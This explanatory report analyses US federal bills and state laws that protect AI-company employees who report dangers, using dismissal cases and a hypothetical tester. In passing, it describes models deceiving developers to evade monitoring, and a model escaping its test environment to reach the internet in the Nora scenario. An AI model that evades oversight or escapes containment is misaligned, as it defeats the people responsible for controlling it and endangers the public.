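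At the listing price, an employee with 10,000 shares would have $830,000 of stock. They could sell 1,000 shares on the first day and 3,500 after the results, and would need a trading plan for the other 5,500. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that these staged limits also apply to former employees. But a schedule published in advance gives the company much less room to single out a critic than a private sale in which it chooses who can take part.

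Staff at listed companies still have money at stake. They normally lose unvested shares if the company dismisses them, and a serious public warning could lower the value of the shares they keep. They cannot safely sell first and warn the public afterwards, because trading on important information that investors don't yet have can be a crime.

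## What does US federal law protect, and what would pending bills add?

Congress has never passed a whistleblower law for AI employees. They rely on statutes about investor fraud, fraud against the government and working conditions. These statutes usually don't protect someone who warns an official about a dangerous but lawful model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect such warnings, but it was still pending in November 2026.

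### The laws already in force

| Law | Who it covers | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | 180 days, to the Labor Department | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal fees |
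| Dodd-Frank Act | People who have reported to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC | Usually six years, in court | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud on the federal government | No fixed list, and internal reports can count | Three years, in court | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses, legal fees |
| Federal contractor statutes | Staff of companies with federal contracts | Contract abuses, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials, or a manager responsible for investigating | Three years, to an inspector general | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal fees |
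| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | Pay or working conditions, raised with or for colleagues | Colleagues, the employer, officials or the public | Six months, to the National Labor Relations Board | Reinstatement, back pay |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, covers staff at Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It has also covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its employees generally can't use the act.

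Even at a listed company, a dangerous model matters under Sarbanes-Oxley only if the company has deceived someone about it. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company that publicly misrepresents a failed cyberattack test. If the company were listed, an employee could reasonably suspect it of misleading investors, and the act would probably protect a report saying so. If the company had published the result honestly and released the model anyway, the employee would have nothing to report under the act.

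Dodd-Frank covers employees of private companies and offers double back pay, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. The ruling affects OpenAI's staff more than Google's, because Sarbanes-Oxley still protects Google's staff when they report internally. Dodd-Frank would protect someone at OpenAI who thinks the company has misled investors only if they report to the SEC in writing before the company retaliates.

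The False Claims Act applies when a company cheats the government. In 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If one of these companies falsely certified that a model had passed a test its contract required, the act would protect an employee who tried to stop the fraud. The employee could also sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, in *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), says the act has recovered about $85 billion since he strengthened it in 1986.

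AI employees may also be protected if their company has federal contracts. Two statutes, one for defence contractors and one for most others, forbid retaliation against employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Neither expressly says that the danger must come from work under the contract. An OpenAI researcher who reported a dangerous model to an inspector general might therefore already be protected by federal law, though a court could decide that the danger must be connected with the contract. No AI employee appears to have tested this. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Gary Peters has asked the Senate to take up a separate bill, S. 874, which would widen protections for contractors' staff.

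Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. By that reasoning, staff who sign a letter asking AI companies to slow down for humanity's sake have a weak claim under Section 7. Staff who ask for protection from retaliation have a stronger one, because retaliation affects their own jobs.

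### How an employee proves retaliation

Sarbanes-Oxley uses a two-step test that Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if there were other reasons. The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that a company would have fired an engineer for poor work even if she had never reported anything. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that its explanation be more likely than not, but it should lose under the clear and convincing standard, which requires the explanation to be highly probable. The law sets no exact percentage for "highly probable".

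The Supreme Court applied the test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's customers about bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. The supervisor had given Murray a strong performance review but soon recommended removing him from the team. UBS fired him in 2012 and blamed financial difficulties.

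A jury awarded Murray about $900,000, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because nobody had told the jury that he had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted out of hostility. This matters for AI companies, where a manager may sincerely think that a persistent critic has become difficult to work with. Firing the critic for a protected disclosure can be retaliation even if the manager bears no malice.

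After that decision, the appeal court rejected the verdict again in February 2025 and ordered a new trial, thirteen years after Murray lost his job. It did so because the judge had let the jury consider whether his report "tended to affect" the dismissal, rather than whether it actually did.

Other laws can require employees to prove more. Under the False Claims Act, many courts require a person suing over a dismissal to prove that the employer would have kept them on if they had not made the report. The engineer in the case above would lose her claim under that test.

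Claimants usually depend on circumstantial evidence, such as timing, a sudden change in how managers treated them, or lenient treatment of colleagues who did the same thing. Good performance reviews also help. In July 2026, Grassley's office received a letter alleging that Meta had dismissed two people after they cooperated with his committee. The letter stressed that both had consistently received exemplary evaluations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*. If so, the evaluations would undercut a claim that they were dismissed for poor work, but would do much less to rebut a claim that they had broken a rule.

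### How often claimants win

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly examined every Labor Department decision on a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint in the act's first three years, more than 700. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates the complaints for the department, found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6%). Employees who then took their cases to the department's administrative judges won 6 of 93 (6.5%).

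These employees often lost before anyone seriously examined the employer's motives. Moberly found that officials read the act's requirements strictly and sometimes misapplied them, for example on which companies and which kinds of report it covered. Employees whose reports fell outside the law got little help from its generous test of causation.

The act has since become more favourable to employees. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline for complaints from 90 to 180 days and made clear that the act covers subsidiaries. The next year the Labor Department's review board relaxed the requirement that a report closely match a specific type of fraud. According to the department's later figures, investigators still upheld only a few percent of complaints, though a much larger share ended in a settlement.

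A low win rate can therefore make employees' prospects look worse than they are. Suppose that, of 100 complaints, 20 settle, 15 employees withdraw, and investigators uphold 3 of the remaining 65. The official win rate is under 5%, but 23 employees received something. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases, and some employees leave the process to sue in federal court, so the cases that investigators decide are probably weaker than average. But employers may also settle weak cases to avoid legal fees, so a settlement doesn't show that retaliation occurred.

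### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

The senior safety executive had opposed the launch of "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. OpenAI says it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove her firing was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company.

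OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. Close timing is often enough to suggest that a report contributed to a dismissal, but the timing would be the same if a genuine complaint about her had happened to arrive that month. Three more revealing facts are not public: when the male employee complained, whether the people who judged the complaint also wanted adult mode released, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct.

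She might never get to argue about why she was dismissed, because no federal whistleblower statute clearly covers her objections. OpenAI is not a listed company, her concerns were about users rather than investors, and section 7 excludes supervisors, and as a senior executive she was almost certainly one. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in force, she could have argued that the product posed a danger to public safety or health. OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for discrimination anyway. That rule would have given her a much better chance, but OpenAI could still have won with, for example, a well-documented complaint that predated her objections.

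### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), also known as S. 1792, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill protects reports about two things:

- **An AI violation** is any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It is also any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
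- **An AI security vulnerability** is a lapse that could let someone acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art, by theft or other means.

An employee needs only a reasonable belief for either. The danger provision matters most because it covers lawful conduct. If the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example told a government agency about the failed cyberattack test, the bill would protect the report without anyone having to decide whether the company had broken a law.

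However, the wording could leave early warnings unprotected. Suppose a tester finds that a model has a dangerous ability and tells her manager at once. If the company fired her the next day, it could argue that she had not reported an AI violation, because it had not yet failed to respond to the danger. A judge would probably resist a reading that punished people for reporting promptly, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

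The definition of a security vulnerability doesn't have this problem, and it sets no minimum level of harm. It would probably have covered the weaknesses Leopold Aschenbrenner described in his 2023 security memo to OpenAI's board. OpenAI could still have fired him for sharing a document with outsiders if it could prove it would have fired him even without the memo.

The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 would have had a less certain claim. They could argue that models with unreadable reasoning endanger public safety, but OpenAI would reply that the danger was neither substantial nor specific until someone could describe a likely harm.

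The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They may report to:

- a regulator, a law enforcement agency or the US attorney general;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer whom they reasonably believe can investigate or act.

Sarbanes-Oxley refers to *federal* agencies, but S. 1792 omits that word, so it would probably protect a report to a state regulator. It should usually protect a report to the board too, although an employer might dispute whether an outside director "works for" the company. It would not protect reports to journalists, watchdog groups or external evaluators such as METR.

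### Procedure, money and contracts

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that this procedure follows Sarbanes-Oxley and spares whistleblowers the long delays common in administrative cases. Either side could demand a jury.

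Under the bill, an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for the complaint but applies the rules for airline workers, which allow 90 days. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. A researcher dismissed on 1 March might therefore have to complain by 30 May, and could sue from late November. If she missed the complaint deadline, she could lose the right to sue as well.

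Another drafting gap concerns proof. The bill applies the contributing-factor test to complaints at the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat it for lawsuits, so an employer could argue that a jury should use a stricter test. Congress probably did not intend either result, and a sentence or two could fix both.

An employee who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone on a salary of $300,000 who was out of work for 14 months would have lost $350,000 and would receive $700,000 before interest. But AI researchers often earn much of their pay in shares, and the bill does not specify whether lost shares count as back pay, which is doubled. If they count only as ordinary compensation, the doubling would apply to a small part of what many researchers lose.

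The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. If a company excluded a former employee from a share sale for reporting a danger to Congress, that person could rely on this wording, although proving the company's reason would still be difficult.

No contract could waive the rights in the bill, so a non-disclosure agreement could not stop a protected report. An employer also could not force the employee into arbitration first. The bill is less clear about trade secrets, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected illegality. An employee who described secret model designs to an official while reporting a danger that broke no law might be accused of disclosing them unlawfully. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

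### The defence-bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections in SA 6115, an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also praised the amendment for extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

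The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft in the House, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest proposal and praise the House draft with more reservations.

The draft would also freeze state AI laws for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze in June, warning that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. If a court decided that the freeze covered state whistleblower protections for AI employees, those employees could gain a federal right and lose a state one. The net effect would depend on which right covered more reports and on whether Congress exempted whistleblower laws from the freeze.

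### What supporters want to add

Groups that support S. 1792 say it already follows good practice in most respects. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) praises its reasonable-belief standard, its protection for internal reports and its limits on forced arbitration. On the Lawfare podcast *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock said he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and that, at most, "it doesn't go far enough".

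AIWI would like S. 1792 to forbid employers to impede a report, as the SEC's rules already do for securities violations. The bill makes a gag clause unenforceable against protected reports but does not punish a company for writing one. The company therefore loses nothing by including the clause, and a departing employee who doesn't know the law may obey it. A company can easily add a sentence preserving the right to report, so it seems a weak objection that contracts need broad confidentiality terms and that employees can consult a lawyer.

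AIWI also points out that the bill does not provide for injunctions, which are court orders that require or forbid an action. An injunction could stop a company from threatening an employee who has not yet made a report. Money paid years later would be of little use at that stage. The airline rules that S. 1792 borrows let the Labor Department order a company to reinstate an employee while the case continues, but only after the department finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred.

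The most contentious gap, which AIWI notes, is that the bill doesn't protect someone who warns the public, even after officials have ignored them. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible because it protects trade secrets, but Congress could still protect public warnings that reveal no technical secrets. Without such a provision, an employee's protection depends on officials understanding the warning, and the federal government has no general AI regulator to receive it.

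The bill offers no financial reward for a successful report either, as Legal 500 notes.

### The case against the bill

Few people have publicly opposed S. 1792. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial resistance from industry in June 2025, though they expected some might appear. One worry is that a broad law would help competitors obtain trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects disclosures only to officials or inside the company. This limit deals well with deliberate theft, because the bill would not protect an employee who gave secrets to a competitor. It does less to prevent leaks by officials or hacks of government offices, so agencies would need secure ways to receive technical reports.

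Employers outside the AI industry have a better objection, which is that the bill could cover ordinary workplace disputes. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a summary for employers, describes the bill as a shield for technology workers "and others". Those others could be a large group, because the bill applies to almost any business and counts any breach of federal law committed during the use of AI as an AI violation. Suppose a delivery company uses AI to plan its drivers' shifts and underpays their overtime. A driver who complained to a supervisor could argue that the bill protected him, even though the dispute is about wages. The bill excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but that exclusion would not clearly cover shift-planning software.

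Supporters can reply that the bill only requires employers not to retaliate, and that a company has no legitimate interest in punishing people who report lawbreaking. That is a good argument for banning retaliation, but it doesn't explain why the driver should get double back pay when a colleague whose shifts a human planned might not. Congress could restrict the clause to breaches that the AI caused or made worse, without weakening the protection for reports of danger.

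Employers may also fear that a poor performer will report something to become hard to dismiss. The contributing-factor test does make such a dismissal riskier, and a company could lose if it kept no record of the poor work, but with good records it can still dismiss the employee. The airline rules also let the Labor Department order someone who files a frivolous complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which is a weak deterrent for a well-paid engineer.

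Some resistance may come from people who oppose AI regulation in general. Broadband Breakfast reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill that included a right for whistleblowers to sue. The White House was objecting to the whole bill, which also required published safety plans and incident reports, so its letter is weak evidence that it opposes whistleblower protection. S. 1792 requires neither safety plans nor incident reports. Obernolte, who introduced the House companion, has also been a leading advocate of overriding state AI laws, which suggests that supporting whistleblower protection is compatible with opposing state AI regulation.

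### Prospects in Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. Legal 500 reports that Senator Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This avoids lengthy debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it.

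The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt failed. It is not clear who objected. A senator who objected on the floor would be named in the Congressional Record, but senators can also tell their party's leaders privately that they will block a bill, and their names may then take longer to become public. Without the name or a stated reason, it is impossible to tell whether the senator disliked the bill itself or wanted something in exchange for letting it through.

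At the start of December, it was also not yet known whether the final defence bill would include SA 6115. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe lawmakers still trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the bill, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. If Congress leaves SA 6115 out and does not pass S. 1792 separately, S. 1792 will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

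Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, so the bill would still need some Republican support. Having Republican sponsors makes that support easier to get. The bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

The incoming Democratic majority has so far talked more about investigating AI companies than about protecting their staff. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how the companies disclose safety incidents. Some Democrats want a select committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems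 help build new models. A new cross-party caucus with more than two dozen House members plans to write AI bills and assess serious incidents as they happen.

S. 1792 would protect employees who assist a congressional inquiry into the matters the bill covers. Until Congress passes it or a similar bill, an OpenAI employee who tells a committee about a danger that breaks no law can rely only on the untested contractor statutes and whatever protection state law provides.

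## What do California, New York and other states protect?

Some states protect AI employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is aimed specifically at frontier developers. Its whistleblower rules cover only staff who work on serious safety incidents, and they protect warnings about lawful conduct only when the possible harm is very large. General employment laws in New York and Illinois protect more people and apply to smaller dangers. State law offers very little protection to an employee who goes to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

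### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents are:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death, injury or property damage;
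- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Testers who look for dangerous abilities and security engineers who guard the weights are almost certainly covered. A recruiter who comes across an alarming email probably isn't. Coverage is less clear for engineers who notice a danger while building models, because the act does not specify whether "responsible" refers to a person's formal job description or to their actual work. The definition excludes contractors, including freelance testers hired to attack a model before release. The act does not mention former employees.

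The three researchers OpenAI fired have a good argument that they were covered. They worked on safety, and a company that can't read a model's reasoning is less likely to catch the model deceiving it. OpenAI could reply that studying how well models can be monitored in general is different from being responsible for the risk of particular incidents.

### What the report must be about

A covered employee may report a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it is "specific and substantial", threatens public health or safety, and results from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack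 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

The employee does not have to think a catastrophe is likely, because the threshold depends on how bad the incident could be. Suppose a tester believes there is a 2% chance that a model will escape and cause $3 billion in damage. Her report might qualify even though the expected damage is only $60 million, but she would have to argue that a 2% risk is "material", which the act does not define. A colleague who was certain that the model would cause $100 million in damage and injure nobody would not qualify, although he expects more harm than she does.

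Employees may also report a breach of the act's transparency rules, without showing that anyone is in danger. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework. If a company's framework promises an outside assessment before each release and the company skips one, an employee can report that. This gives staff a reason to read the framework, though it also encourages companies to promise less in it.

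### Who may receive it

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Reports to an in-house lawyer who investigates every kind of misconduct might not be protected, because the lawyer may neither have authority over the employee nor be a covered employee.

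SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but does not list the office as a recipient of protected reports. An employee who used its public form to warn about a danger that broke no law might have no protection under the act.

The attorney general may share employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the reports, which should be the first official indication of how many employees have used the law.

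### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still be unprotected if the company identifies them.

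### Proof and remedies

SB 53 uses the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's two-step test, which puts the heavier burden of proof on the company. Employees can sue to enforce the whistleblower rules (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), but only the attorney general can sue over the transparency rules.

The most useful remedy is probably a temporary injunction. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the whistleblower rules, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An injunction could therefore help a dismissed researcher long before a trial. But the order can't stop a company from punishing unrelated conduct, and the two sides would usually disagree about what counts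 as unrelated.

The act also forbids company contracts that block protected reports, while S. 1792 would not. But it sets no fine for retaliation. Its civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches such as missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements. A company that loses a retaliation case would have to pay the employee's losses and perhaps legal fees, which might not deter a frontier developer much.

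The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists one year as the usual deadline for filing a complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner. If that deadline applies to SB 53, the three researchers have until late September 2027 to file.

### How legislators narrowed the bill

SB 53 was a compromise that mainly required companies to publish information. In 2024 Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build in a way to shut down their models. Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

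In July 2025 the bill still protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), which approved the bill 10 to 0. By September it protected only employees. The committee said legislators had changed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Khalid (2026) said in a radio interview with Winshell, *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, that several AI companies had lobbied against the bill and that internet freedom advocates thought the final law no longer protected whistleblowers effectively.

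The California Governor's Office (2025) defended SB 53 as a response to the state's expert report on frontier AI, which recommended balancing transparency against security risks. Protecting only a narrow class of employees limits how many people can lawfully pass on secrets, and safety staff can judge better than most whether a danger is real.

But neither point is a strong reason to exclude the rest of the workforce. SB 53, like S. 1792, does not protect anyone who gives secrets to a competitor, and covering more employees would not change that. Safety staff may also learn of a new architecture later than the engineers who build it. And the company decides who is responsible for safety, which gives it some control over who is protected.

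### California's general whistleblower law

Employees outside SB 53's narrow class can use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. According to a guide by Smith (2026), it covers almost every employer in the state and reports of violations of almost any law. It protects reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also protects an employee who the company mistakenly believes made a report, which could help someone wrongly suspected in a leak investigation.

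Section 1102.5 protects employees only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation, so it does not cover reports that a lawful model is dangerous. It does cover reports of SB 53 violations, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who fall outside its own whistleblower protections. An engineer with no safety duties would be protected for reporting that the company had misled the public about a model's risks, but not for reporting that an honestly described model was too dangerous to release.

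Courts have interpreted section 1102.5 in whistleblowers' favour. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint company's sales representative complained that his manager had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. The company later fired him, citing poor performance. The California Supreme Court held that the two-step test also applies to claims under this section. In 2023 it held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the problem. That could matter at an AI company, where a manager may have seen a failed test before the tester complains about it.

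An employer that retaliates is liable for damages and a $10,000 civil penalty, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that could cause difficulty for AI staff. SB 53's whistleblower rules contain no such exception.

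### New York's Labor Law

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers many of the reports that California leaves out. The law, as published by the New York State Senate, protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice the employee reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022, the practice had to be both illegal and dangerous.

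New York's law applies to every kind of job and does not require 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, as the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website shows. It protects employees who refuse to take part in a dangerous practice, so a tester could refuse to sign off on a release.

The main risk for employees under New York's law is reporting in the wrong order. Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025) reproduces the rule that an employee must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions for an employee who reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy or conceal evidence, or already knows about the problem and won't fix it. Another exception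 covers an imminent and serious danger to the public. Employees have two years to sue.

New York's Section 740 will probably not help someone who works in San Francisco, even if their company also has an office in New York. Frontier developers do most of their work in California, so New York's better law protects fewer of their staff than California's does.

### New York's appeal to AI workers

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who work for AI companies to report dangerous or potentially illegal conduct. They can report anonymously through her office's online portal, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her alert did not name a company or an investigation.

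The portal gives employees somewhere to report, but it creates no new protection from retaliation. Someone who uses it without first telling the company could lose the protection of section 740 unless an exception applies. This is less likely to matter if the report is anonymous, because a company can't knowingly punish a person it hasn't identified. But a technical complaint may include details that only a few people knew, which could reveal who wrote it.

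Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warns that a company that reasonably expects an investigation by James's office may already have a duty to preserve documents.

James will also enforce New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. On 17 November James announced a unit to lead enforcement. It appears to be the first state team devoted entirely to AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

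An early version of the RAISE Act had its own ban on retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final act appears to have dropped it. The omission probably matters less in New York than it would elsewhere, because section 740 already covers reports of illegal conduct and of dangerous but lawful conduct. Once the RAISE Act is in force, an employee who discloses a safety incident that the company failed to report will be reporting a breach of law.

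### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together set a national standard for reporting serious incidents. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report dangers that break no law. Unlike employees in New York, they do not have to tell their employer before going to the government.

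The Illinois Whistleblower Act also protects disclosures to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer. If METR had a contract to assess an AI company's models, an employee of that company could argue that the Act protects disclosures to a supervisor at METR. Legislators were probably thinking of staff who work at a client's premises, so a court might reject the argument. Still, the provision may be an exception to Charlie Bullock's view that no law protects disclosures to outside safety organisations.

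The Legal 500 lists Connecticut among the states that recently passed laws on subjects such as frontier models and chatbots. An older Connecticut statute, section 31-51q, could be more useful to an employee who wants to speak publicly. It lets private-sector workers sue an employer that disciplines them for exercising their constitutional right to free speech. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's supreme court held that this protection can cover what employees say as part of their jobs, including speech about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety.

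Employees lose Connecticut's protection if their speech substantially interferes with their work or their working relationship with the employer. An AI company would probably argue that giving confidential test results to a newspaper interfered with both. Few employees of frontier developers are likely to work in Connecticut anyway.

### A tester's report under each law

Suppose Nora tests models for a large frontier developer. A model due for release in two weeks breaks out of its test environment and reaches the internet in 3 of 200 runs. Nora thinks the planned safeguards won't stop this from happening after release. The model hasn't harmed anyone, the company has followed its safety framework, and its draft public report describes the result honestly.

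An AI company may have no clear legal duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

The table assumes that Nora works in the state in question, reveals no more than she needs to, and loses her job because of the report. The last row treats S. 1792 as if Congress had passed it.

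| Law | Her manager | State attorney general | External evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably fears a catastrophe | Protected on the same condition | Not protected | Not protected |
| California, section 1102.5 | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York, section 740 | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected, but usually only if she first tried to tell the company | Not protected | Not protected |
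| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Protected if she believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific | Protected on the same condition | Possibly, if the evaluator has a contract with the company | Not protected |
| Connecticut, section 31-51q | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, but the company has a stronger defence |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected | Not protected |

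As a tester, Nora is a covered employee under SB 53, but she would have to meet its catastrophic-risk threshold, which would be harder. The act lists evading human control among the things a dangerous model might do, but she would also need to plausibly explain how an escape could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack would help her show that escaped agents can break into other companies' systems, but she would still have to explain why the next attack could be much worse.

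In New York and Illinois, Nora could describe a smaller danger, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. The company would say that 3 escapes in 200 runs showed only that something might go wrong, not a specific danger. She could answer by pointing to what the model did in those runs and how it did it.

S. 1792 might not cover Nora's first report to her manager, because the company would not yet have failed to respond to the danger. If the company then decided to release the model without better safeguards, she would have a much stronger claim to protection for a later report to the attorney general.

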